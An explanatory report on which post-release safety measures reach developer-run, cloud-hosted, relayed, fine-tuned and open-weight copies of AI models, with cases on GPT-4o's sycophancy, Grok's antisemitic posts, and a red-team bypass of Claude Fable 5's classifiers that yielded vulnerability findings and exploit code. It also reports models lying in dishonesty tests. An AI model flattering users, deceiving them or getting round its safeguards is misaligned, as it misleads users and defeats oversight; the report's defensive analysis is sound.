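# Which safety fixes reach resold and fine-tuned copies of an AI model

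## What a model copy is, who runs it, and what it means to reach it

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run the model. The company that trained the model, its developer, decides who gets the file. OpenAI and Anthropic share the weights of their best models with only a few partners, and customers pay to send text to the models and get text back. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2.

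Flaws often turn up after release. A user may find a way to get working malware out of the model, or the model may misbehave in a setting nobody thought to test. The developer can usually respond without withdrawing the model. It can rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation, train a smaller model to block certain requests, cap a customer's usage, or close the customer's account. How much these measures help depends on where the flawed model is running. By then, copies may be running in the developer's own data centres and in Amazon's and Microsoft's. A bank may have trained a copy further on its own records, and if the developer published the weights, a stranger may be running one on a laptop. A fix made in one of these places doesn't reach the others until somebody applies it there.

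A copy of a model is any running or stored instance of its weights, altered or not, that someone can use. A safety measure reaches a copy if it changes what users can get from that copy. These definitions can be hard to apply because several pieces of software, often belonging to different companies, produce a model's answer.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose a shopper types a question into the chatbot on a shop's website. The shop's software combines the question with its own instructions to the model (the system prompt, which might say to be polite and stick to the shop's products), the earlier messages and perhaps a page from the returns policy. It sends all this to an endpoint, the network address that receives requests for the model. Software behind the endpoint checks the key sent with the request, finds the account it belongs to and checks that the account is within its limits.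 On many services, a classifier then scans the request. The classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. The chips then use the main model's weights to compute the answer a fragment of a word at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities that depend on everything before it. A classifier may scan the answer too, and the shop's software can trim it before the shopper sees it.

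Microsoft describes nearly this path for the OpenAI models it sells through Foundry, its catalogue of AI models for business customers. The service can add material from the customer's own files to the prompt, and it checks prompts and answers for harmful content in real time. A separate monitoring system looks for patterns of abuse and can pass samples to reviewers. Microsoft also says the models are stateless, meaning they store no prompts or answers. Repeated abuse therefore doesn't change a model's weights or make it better at resisting the same trick. Someone has to make the fix, and there are four layers where they can do it.

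The deepest layer is the weights. A developer can train the model further so that it refuses certain requests, or try to remove a dangerous skill. Either change produces a new file, which affects a copy only once whoever runs that copy loads it in place of the old one.

The serving software around the weights includes the classifiers, the code that caps request length, and the setting that determines which version of the weights a model's name points to. Whoever operates the servers can change all of this without training the main model.

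Accounts and contracts form another layer, which determines who may hold a key, how many requests they may send, and which uses are forbidden. Measures at this layer act on people and companies, so they work only as well as the operator knows who its customers are.

The finished product, such as the shop's chatbot, ChatGPT or a coding editor, comes last. Whoever builds the product writes its system prompt and chooses which tools the model can use. If OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT's system prompt, the shop's chatbot will behave as it did before, even if both run on the same weights.

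### The first systematic list of fixes

*Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains the first systematic list of what a developer can do after releasing a model. Its central table is based largely on an appendix about deployment safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues from earlier in 2023. Researchers had already written plenty about testing models before release, but O'Brien, Ee and Williams noted that very little public work existed on what to do afterwards.

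They sorted the available measures into five groups:

- User restrictions: blocking particular people or groups, or keeping a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it.
- Frequency limits: caps on prompts, on calls to outside software, on the number of users, or on the number of applications that anyone can build on the model.
- Capability restrictions: shorter inputs, filters on answers, an end to customer fine-tuning, or further training to remove a dangerous ability.
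- Use-case restrictions: a ban on high-stakes applications, for example, or limits on the tools that a model can operate.
- Shutdown, which runs from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

Measures are grouped by what they restrict, which is probably the right approach for a developer weighing options in an emergency, but the groups don't match the four layers. The capability group, for example, includes both filtering answers, which happens in the serving software, and retraining, which changes the weights. A company whose model runs on somebody else's servers may be unable to do either without help, or may have to wait far longer for one than for the other. O'Brien and colleagues also separate quick containment from the slower repair of the root cause, and warn that the repair can take extensive experimentation and testing because a patch may introduce new faults.

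The framework applies to models that people use through an interface that the developer or some other upstream party controls. Their examples were GPT-4 and Claude. They called the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models with published weights, such as Llama 2 and BLOOM.

The three invented emergencies that O'Brien and colleagues use to explain their method illustrate this boundary. In each, the company in trouble sells its model through its own API (the interface through which other software sends requests), so it can act within hours. One company brings back a cap on prompts per hour, exempting a few customers such as emergency services. Another finds that attackers are using a different firm's leaked model to get past its filters. It switches off its own model at once, but no one in the scenario can do anything about the leaked one. The most the company manages is to get a copy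 and train its own defences against it.

None of the three stories involves a partner company selling the model, but the advice does cover partners. O'Brien and colleagues told developers to keep records of who has access to a model and how, who else holds the full weights, and where the model is running. If a partner holds the weights, they wanted the developer to bind it to carry out the corrections the developer decides on. This may have seemed a minor point in 2023, but it now applies to a large part of how businesses buy AI.

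### The kinds of copy, and who runs them

It is fairly clear who controls the model in the developer's own apps and API, because the developer runs the servers, holds the accounts and, in its apps, also writes the system prompt.

Cloud companies also sell these models to customers who prefer to buy everything from one supplier. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude in two ways with similar names. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the customer signs in with an AWS account and pays through AWS, but the AWS gateway forwards the request to Anthropic, which runs the model, sets the rate limits and processes the data. New models typically arrive there on the same day as on Anthropic's own API. In the second, Amazon Bedrock, which is AWS's own marketplace for models, AWS does all of this, and new features follow AWS's schedule. AWS's documentation describes the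 same division of responsibilities.

The hardware a model copy runs on is a poor guide to who operates it. Anthropic may run requests outside AWS for Claude Platform workspaces created before 18 September 2026, and it uses AWS infrastructure for newer ones. In both cases, Anthropic operates the service and can change its filters.

Claude in Microsoft Foundry works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two options, one running on Microsoft's Azure cloud and the other on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic operates both. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, which announced the Azure version, states that "Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor." (Inference means running a trained model.) If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation on the Azure version, the text stays on Azure, where Anthropic can review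 it, and the classifier scores go to Anthropic's systems. Microsoft keeps some control over rate limits, since customers request increases through Azure.

Bedrock is the clearest example of a copy that the partner operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns a separate account for each model provider in each region where the service runs. The providers have no access to these accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. After a provider delivers a model, AWS puts a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software in these accounts. If Anthropic then improves the original, nothing in this arrangement suggests that the copy changes by itself. AWS would have to receive the new version and install it.

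AWS may also run its own classifiers on other companies' models and suspend customers who break a provider's rules, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A developer can still set conditions. Anthropic, for example, requires human review of customers' prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS carries out this review itself. AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days, its own staff may read it, and none of it goes to Anthropic. Bedrock refuses requests from any customer who has not agreed to the review.

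Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5 clearance, which are security grades that the US government requires of cloud services handling its more sensitive data. It also recommends Bedrock to organisations that want AWS as their only data processor. Some of the customers with the most at stake therefore use the copies that Anthropic is least able to fix by itself.

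Microsoft runs the OpenAI models it sells, hosting them in its own Azure environment. It states that they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, and it does not pass prompts or answers to OpenAI. Any human review is done by Microsoft's employees. The policy covers what Microsoft calls Azure Direct Models. Its catalogue entry for *gpt-5.6-terra*, an OpenAI model of July 2026, carries that label and the words "managed by Microsoft". Microsoft also released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, through its own limited-access programme. A customer can therefore choose Claude and a GPT model from one catalogue, on one bill, and get one copy run by Anthropic and another run by Microsoft.

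AWS almost certainly runs the copies of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, though the evidence for them is less direct. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that the models had become available there, with AWS's access controls and audit logs around every call and no sharing of customer data with model providers. Amazon says that agents built on OpenAI's models with its tools do all their inference on Bedrock. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) credits Bedrock's own inference engine with the model's performance and security, and the rule that providers have no access to the deployment accounts makes no exception for OpenAI. According to the same announcement, customers can also set up Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to use the model on Bedrock, in which case OpenAI makes the product and AWS serves the model inside it.

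Many products hold no weights. A relay is a gateway or application that passes its users' requests to someone else's endpoint. The coding editor Cursor is a familiar example. In a support thread, *Bedrock – Fable 5*, Cursor staff explained that Claude requests from the editor could go through Cursor's standard connection to Anthropic or through the customer's own Bedrock account. The editor's menu looks much the same on either route, but a different company receives the requests.

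Customers also make their own copies by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples. The service often stores the result as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that loads on top of the unchanged original. Microsoft promises that fine-tuned models on its service are for the customer's exclusive use, but Microsoft still runs the servers. For models from its wider catalogue, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes an arrangement in which the customer cannot download the fine-tuned version. The same document describes two arrangements that give the customer more control. In one, Microsoft places a model's weights on virtual machines (rented computers inside its data centres) that the customer manages. In the other, the customer downloads the model, runs it anywhere, and is responsible for how it processes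 data.

That leaves isolated installations and open weights. An isolated installation is a copy inside a network, usually a government's, without a working connection to the developer. Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot see either kind of copy in use, but it normally knows who owns an isolated installation and has a signed contract with them, which is not true of open weights that strangers have downloaded thousands of times.

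### Four degrees of reach

The degrees run from easy to impossible, according to who has to do something before a fix takes effect.

The easiest copies to fix are those the developer can change alone. Anthropic, for example, can put a new filter in front of its own API and Claude Platform on AWS without asking Amazon. Other copies are harder to reach because the host must act. The developer can send new weights or a request, but the cloud company decides when to install or comply. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Anthropic models on Bedrock. Copies are harder still to reach when only the customer can act, as with weights on machines the customer manages. The developer can publish a corrected version and write to everyone it knows about, but it depends on them to install it. A responsible owner of downloaded weights also belongs in this group,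 because they can always install an update. The hardest copies to reach are those whose holders want the flaw, because nobody who can change them has a reason to.

| Copy | Who runs the serving software | Degree of reach for a new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own apps and API | The developer | Developer acts alone |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Developer acts alone |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Developer acts alone |
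| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Host must act |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Host must act |
| OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS, almost certainly | Host must act |
| Catalogue model on machines the customer manages | The customer | Only the customer can act |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever downloaded them | The holder, or nobody |

The table covers one measure, and the degree of reach can differ for another. For example, a customer might run a chatbot on Claude in Bedrock. Anthropic can tighten its usage policy on its own, but AWS has to install any new weights, and only the customer writes the chatbot's system prompt. The degree of reach depends on both the measure and the copy, so the question "Does the fix reach Bedrock?" can only be answered for a specific fix.

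Some copies in the bottom row can still be shut down. O'Brien and colleagues point out in an appendix that most large-scale use of AI happens in cloud companies' data centres, because big models need more memory than most people own. A cloud company can therefore detect and shut down a harmful deployment of an open model on its own machines, even though the developer has lost all control of the file. This moves some open-weight copies up to the degree at which the host must act, but only for shutdown, and it does little about small models or people with their own chips.

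A developer that runs the servers can cut a customer off in seconds, but doing so may breach its contract. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted developers to write such corrections into their terms beforehand and to require customers to keep a fallback, especially in critical infrastructure.

### A hard case: the relay that resells the developer's API

A relay that buys access from OpenAI and resells it holds no weights, so by the definition above it has no copy of its own. Its customers are using OpenAI's copy, even though they have no account with OpenAI, pay someone else, and may not know which company's servers they are using.

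When OpenAI changes the weights behind its API, the relay's customers get answers from the new weights from the next request on. A new classifier takes effect the same way, because every request still passes through OpenAI's servers, and neither change needs the relay's consent. An intermediary can also be unable to override a block set upstream. In the support thread *Bedrock – Fable 5*, a Cursor customer had trouble using Claude Fable 5 through his own Bedrock account, and Cursor's staff replied in a later post that the error came straight from AWS. AWS determines the retention setting from the customer's account, region by region, and Cursor sends no such setting with its requests, so it could not override the block.

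A relay makes it harder for the developer to ban individual users. OpenAI sees one customer, the relay, with perhaps thousands of people behind it. It can limit or suspend the whole relay, but to stop one user who is building malware, it needs the relay to identify or block that user. O'Brien and colleagues called these people second-order users, noted that they are harder to identify, and thought developers would need identity checks and data-sharing rules to deal with them. The developer can still apply a classifier to the same copy without the relay's help.

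Worse, a relay can have more than one supplier. The commercial reseller APIYI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra Text Generation*, advertises the same OpenAI model over three lines: one to OpenAI directly, one through Azure, and one at half price under the name "Codex_Reverse". This is the vendor's description of its own service, and outsiders can't easily check where a given request goes. If it is accurate, two APIYI customers who request the same model by the same name can be using copies run by different operators. A filter that OpenAI adds to its own API would cover the direct line, but Microsoft would have to act for the Azure line. If OpenAI suspended the reseller, the reseller could move all its customers to Azure the same day, and little besides the route would change.

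The definition still holds if it is applied to the endpoint that serves the request, regardless of which seller's name is on the service. When people use a model through someone else's product, the builder of that product writes the system prompt, so a correction that OpenAI or Anthropic makes to the instructions in its own apps doesn't reach them.

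## System-prompt changes

A system-prompt edit is usually a developer's quickest fix, because it only replaces some text and leaves the weights unchanged. The next conversation starts with the new instructions.

A safety fix made by editing the developer's system prompt usually reaches only the developer's own products, because customers who call the API send their own system prompt or none. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude web, desktop and mobile apps begin every conversation with a prompt from Anthropic, and updates to it "do not apply to the Claude API".

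On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests while investigating complaints about the quality of Claude Code's work. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes problems in Claude Code, the office agent Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, to this edit and two other changes. The API was unaffected. Customers who build on Anthropic's toolkit can therefore pick up its mistakes, and presumably its corrections, while customers who call the model directly get neither.

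Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on every prompt change to Claude Code and to release riskier changes gradually. This is sensible, but it makes prompt edits slower and so less attractive in an emergency.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

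Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden prompt, compared the versions from before and after the fix. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, posted both versions. The older one included an instruction for ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as the conversation went on. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI blamed the launch prompt for the flattery and wrote that the company had "found an antidote".

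In its later account, OpenAI attributes more of the problem to training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Adding a few sentences to the prompt couldn't undo that. OpenAI said only that the edit was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", and published no measurement of how much it helped. This is close to O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between quick containment and slower repair, and OpenAI was probably right to start with containment.

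Both that account and OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, cover only ChatGPT. In them, OpenAI mentions neither its API nor the copies of its models that Microsoft runs. Those versions may never have had the fault, since OpenAI describes the release as an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. But if a business had told GPT-4o through the API to match its customers' mood, OpenAI's edit would not have helped. The business would have had to notice the problem and rewrite its own prompt.

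Still, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so an edit to just one product can reach most of the people a flaw affects.

### Grok's offensive posts

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which has its own apps and also replies to posts on the social network X through the account @grok. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that supplies @grok with instructions, and the update restored some old ones. The account then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

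Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and tried removing parts of the instructions to find the ones responsible. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply engagingly, like a human. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot. The company then deleted the old code, reorganised the system around it and promised to publish the new prompt on GitHub.

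These measures applied only to Grok's X account. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, xAI traced the fault to code upstream of the bot and called it "independent of the underlying language model". People could still talk to Grok privately while the X account was frozen, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI did not describe any repair to the API.

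Musk's comments seem to conflict with the claim that the model was not at fault. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, trying to keep Grok away from both political extremes, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (reproduced in Maginative, 2025). The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison (2025), similarly objected that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism by tweaking a system prompt, so even if the prompt set Grok off, xAI had been lax about the model's safety.

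I don't think the two explanations exclude each other.

The prompt may have triggered the behaviour while training left the model prone to it. If so, xAI fixed @grok by deleting the lines but left the weakness in the weights. An API customer using the same weights could trigger the behaviour again with an ordinary request for engaging, human-sounding replies.

Within days, xAI edited prompts again, this time for its new model, Grok 4. When people asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI told the model to rely on its own analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity, and later added "even when asked" to the second instruction (Willison, 2025). In the revised prompt, xAI commented that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

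xAI shared these edits in a public GitHub repository. SpaceXAI, the name the company now uses there, describes the contents as prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. API customers' prompts are outside that description.

### Instructions added to customers' requests

For its API, xAI has used a separate, fixed safety prompt, which it places before every conversation and follows with the customer's own system prompt, according to its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The safety prompt tells the model to refuse requests that show clear intent to commit serious crimes, such as hacking or making weapons. Customers can add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content. xAI also trained Grok Code Fast 1 to put the safety policy above the customer's instructions, and the customer's instructions above the user's, according to the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025).

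Edits to a system prompt normally reach only the developer's own apps. xAI is an exception because its software adds text to each API request, so xAI can change the instructions for every API customer by editing that text once, without asking them.

xAI says the added safety prompt greatly reduces harmful answers, but it published no scores without the prompt, so outsiders can't separate the prompt's effect from that of training. With the prompt, Grok 4 Fast answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's test, and at most 1% when testers hid a jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals) in the system prompt. In a test of harmful tasks with several steps, it complied 8% of the time with reasoning on and 10% with it off.

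Whether a partner cloud applies the safety prompt depends on who runs the servers. xAI sold Grok Code Fast 1 through its API and through unnamed "third-party partners", and stated that all production deployments insert the safety prompt. A partner that forwards requests to xAI would get the prompt automatically. A cloud company running the weights itself would have to insert the prompt in its own serving software and update it whenever xAI changed it. xAI's statement implies that any such partner did so, but no partner has publicly confirmed this.

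The practice may also have changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) describes training the model to refuse and filtering its inputs, and mentions no fixed safety prompt. But the card announces the model for xAI's consumer web and mobile apps and doesn't describe how xAI handles API requests, so it doesn't show what API customers get.

### How much a prompt can change

System prompts work well for changing a model's tone, the length of its answers, the subjects it brings up and what it tells people about itself. They can also hide a fault that came from training. GPT-5.5 often put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to rewards used to train a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5's training had started, so it added an instruction to Codex to keep the creatures out.

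OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction about goblins. Removing that instruction is harmless, but a user could remove one meant to prevent harm in the same way. The instruction is also part of Codex, not GPT-5.5, so a customer who runs Codex on a partner's servers should still get it, while a customer who calls GPT-5.5 directly with its own prompt would not.

An instruction in a prompt is only one influence on a model's answer. xAI's main safeguard against deception in Grok 4 was a system prompt telling the model to be honest. To test it, xAI put the model in situations that rewarded lying, asked separately what it believed, and counted how often its answers contradicted those beliefs. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 43% with the prompt in place. xAI reports that the prompt sharply reduced deception but doesn't give the rate without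 it.

Training a model to follow system prompts more closely should make the developer's edits more effective, but it also makes harmful prompts more effective. In xAI's automated tests of cooperation with misuse, system prompts that encouraged misuse succeeded 16% of the time with Grok 4 and 32% with Grok 4.20. xAI attributes the rise to better instruction-following, and suggests this may also be why Grok 4.20 lied less, at 27%. However, Grok 4.20 refused nearly everything when testers put jailbreaks in the system prompt of a single-question chat, so the weakness seems to depend on the setting. Anyone with API access can usually write a system prompt, and the developer's own edits don't apply there unless the developer inserts them.

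A system prompt is a poor last safeguard against dangerous requests. Refusals trained into the weights are copied with them, and a classifier can block a request before it reaches the model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes the company's most basic safeguard as both training and instructing its models to refuse, with heightened safeguards added for some requests.

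### Prompt text that customers can copy

A developer that can't edit its customers' prompts can still suggest wording. xAI did this for Grok 4 Fast, whose standard safety prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. It published a few sentences for customers to add, including "Answer factual questions truthfully and do not mislead the user." The addition cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning on, but only from 63% to 54% with reasoning off. xAI therefore recommended both the text and the reasoning mode to customers whose products depend on truthfulness.

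xAI could have put those sentences into the prompt it already added to every request. It may have held back because some customers have good reasons to want a model that will say false things, such as a game company writing a dishonest character. Whatever the reason, only the customers who read the advice and acted on it got the improvement.

Unlike the developer's own edits, suggested text works across company boundaries, because a customer can paste it into a chatbot that runs on a partner cloud or on downloaded weights without waiting for the host to install anything. Its effect may differ between models, and Anthropic's experience with the word limit suggests that customers should test even a single added line. Suggested text also does nothing to stop a customer who wants the bad behaviour.

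Customers can also borrow from the prompts that developers publish for their own apps, but these are incomplete. Anthropic publishes one version of its current core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the other versions private. When Willison checked xAI's repository in July 2025, the line about offending the politically correct did not appear in the history of its published prompts. Customers who compared their own prompts with the published ones would have had no warning about this wording, which xAI later blamed.

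## Input and output classifiers

A classifier checks text that passes through the developer's servers regardless of who wrote the system prompt, so a new classifier can cover API customers as well as the developer's own apps.

### From the check to the block

Claude Fable 5, for example, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that scan every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

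If the request passes, the checks continue while the model writes its answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through an answer, and that customers should discard any partial output. But many products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the user may have read part of it before the refusal arrives.

A classifier usually gives the text a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the software acts. The simplest action is to refuse. Anthropic's API then returns a label for the policy area: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or other breaches of the usage policy. Not all of these labels concern safety, since the rule on competing models comes from Anthropic's commercial terms. A customer's system prompt that tells Claude to write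 out its reasoning before answering can trigger the label for extracting reasoning, and Anthropic advises those customers to change the prompt.

The operator can also pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's apps send blocked Fable 5 requests to one of its Opus models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that detect suspicious activity and route the riskiest traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. For some biology and cybersecurity requests, OpenAI's products run a further check that delays the answer and may withhold it, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

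False alarms do less harm when a flagged request goes to a somewhat weaker model instead of ending the conversation. A nurse whose harmless question triggers the biology classifier still gets an answer, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms.

### Missed harm and false alarms

Suppose that in one day a service receives 100 requests about computer security from people planning attacks and 100,000 from programmers, students and security staff. The classifier scores each request from 0 to 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

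| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 99 | 1 | 5,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 30 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 30 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only nine more harmful requests and blocks about 440 more harmless ones for each. At that setting the classifier blocks only 5% of harmless requests, but there are a thousand times as many of them as harmful ones, so nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless.

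Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the classifier. If retraining let it catch the same 99 attacks while blocking 750 harmless requests, the operator would lose no safety.

The worse a miss would be, the more false alarms are worth accepting. Anthropic thought that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Anthropic also deliberately blocks cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier may then reach only the harmless material in the margin.

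Attackers can also try again. If a classifier stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator may notice the pattern, but a high blocking rate offers less protection against a patient attacker than against a casual one. Repeated attempts can also cost money. Anthropic charges for refused requests in biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction, even when the customer receives no text, because it measures few false alarms in those areas. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests refused before the customer receives any text, which suggests that its cyber classifier blocks a lot of legitimate work.

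### The same weights with and without classifiers

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, only Fable 5 includes the safety classifiers that can decline requests.

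Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are also a single model under two sets of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards on, and when they intervened on a cybersecurity task, Claude Opus 4.8 finished it. Some of the gap could be chance, but the interventions probably explain most of it.

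A classifier is part of the serving software, so it covers only the copies whose traffic passes through it. That traffic includes requests that arrive through a relay. If Anthropic retrains Fable 5's classifier, nothing changes for Mythos 5 partners, even though the two models have the same weights.

### The June 2026 update to Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to it and Anthropic suspended access until 1 July. The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. With their prompting, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

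While the model was off the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at this behaviour. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases may be too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% applies to one technique, and the classifier's protection against others may differ. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model proof against every bypass. Its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts the company tested or the size of the increase in false alarms. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

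Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. That makes the fix look slightly odd, because Opus 4.8 also answers the requests that the new classifier blocks. Handing those requests to Opus 4.8 can keep Fable 5's additional hacking skills out of reach, but it can't withhold anything Opus 4.8 does just as well. Opus 4.8 does have its own blocks, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists exploit work among the activities they stop by default.

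Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses, which stay inside the safety margin, from narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour and universal ones that unlock a whole class of them. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people could find it. A shared scale might also help fixes reach resold copies, since a cloud company that accepts the score has a reason to install the fix quickly. So far Anthropic has proposed a faster response only for itself, with immediate first measures against the most severe bypasses, and has mentioned no deadline for the companies that host its models.

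### Loosening a classifier

Anthropic's next big change, by contrast, was meant to make its biology classifier trigger less often on harmless requests. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content to allow or block, to spell out harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and risky research questions. Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology-related handovers in its tests. It gives no matching figure for how much harmful content the classifier misses, saying only that it still generally triggers where it should.

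Anthropic dates the update to 6 August on its own apps and the Claude Platform, its API service, with Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "to follow". A delay on Bedrock is unsurprising, since AWS runs the servers. But Anthropic itself operates Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Foundry, and doesn't need a partner's consent to add a new filter to either, so even a developer that can act alone doesn't necessarily update every service at once. Anthropic gives no reason for the delay. It may test and release each service separately, and it was probably in less of a hurry than it would be with a fix that tightened the rules.

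Retraining also depends on finding the classifier's mistakes. AWS itself reviews flagged Fable traffic on Bedrock and passes none of the text to Anthropic, so Anthropic is likely to learn of errors there more slowly than errors on its own services, and mostly through customer complaints.

By September Anthropic had loosened its cybersecurity rules as well. It now lets customers use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them, and it expects about 60% fewer cyber interventions in an average Claude Code session. Part of that drop comes from the rule change, so it overstates how much more accurate the classifier has become. Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so two months later Anthropic permitted on the new model much of what it had trained the June classifier to block on the old one.

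### What a blocked customer sees

Anthropic's apps send a blocked request to Opus 4.8 if it concerns hacking or to Opus 5 if it concerns biology. They show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

On Bedrock, a refusal reaches the customer's software as a normal response, with the web's standard success code of 200 and the word "refusal" in a field called "stop_reason", according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. AWS warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and tells customers to plan for refusals as a main path through their software. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the same code for the newer model. To get an answer, the customer's software has to send the request again to Opus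 5 or Opus 4.8. AWS says some refusals include a token that makes the second attempt cheaper if the software uses it within five minutes.

Like Bedrock, Anthropic's own API returns a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback, so much of the difference is between finished apps and raw access to the model. The API does offer a beta option that makes Anthropic's servers retry the request on Opus within the same call. Google Cloud has two versions of Claude, and according to Anthropic, the option also works on the one Anthropic manages. Customers on Google's own version, like those on Bedrock, have to arrange the retry themselves.

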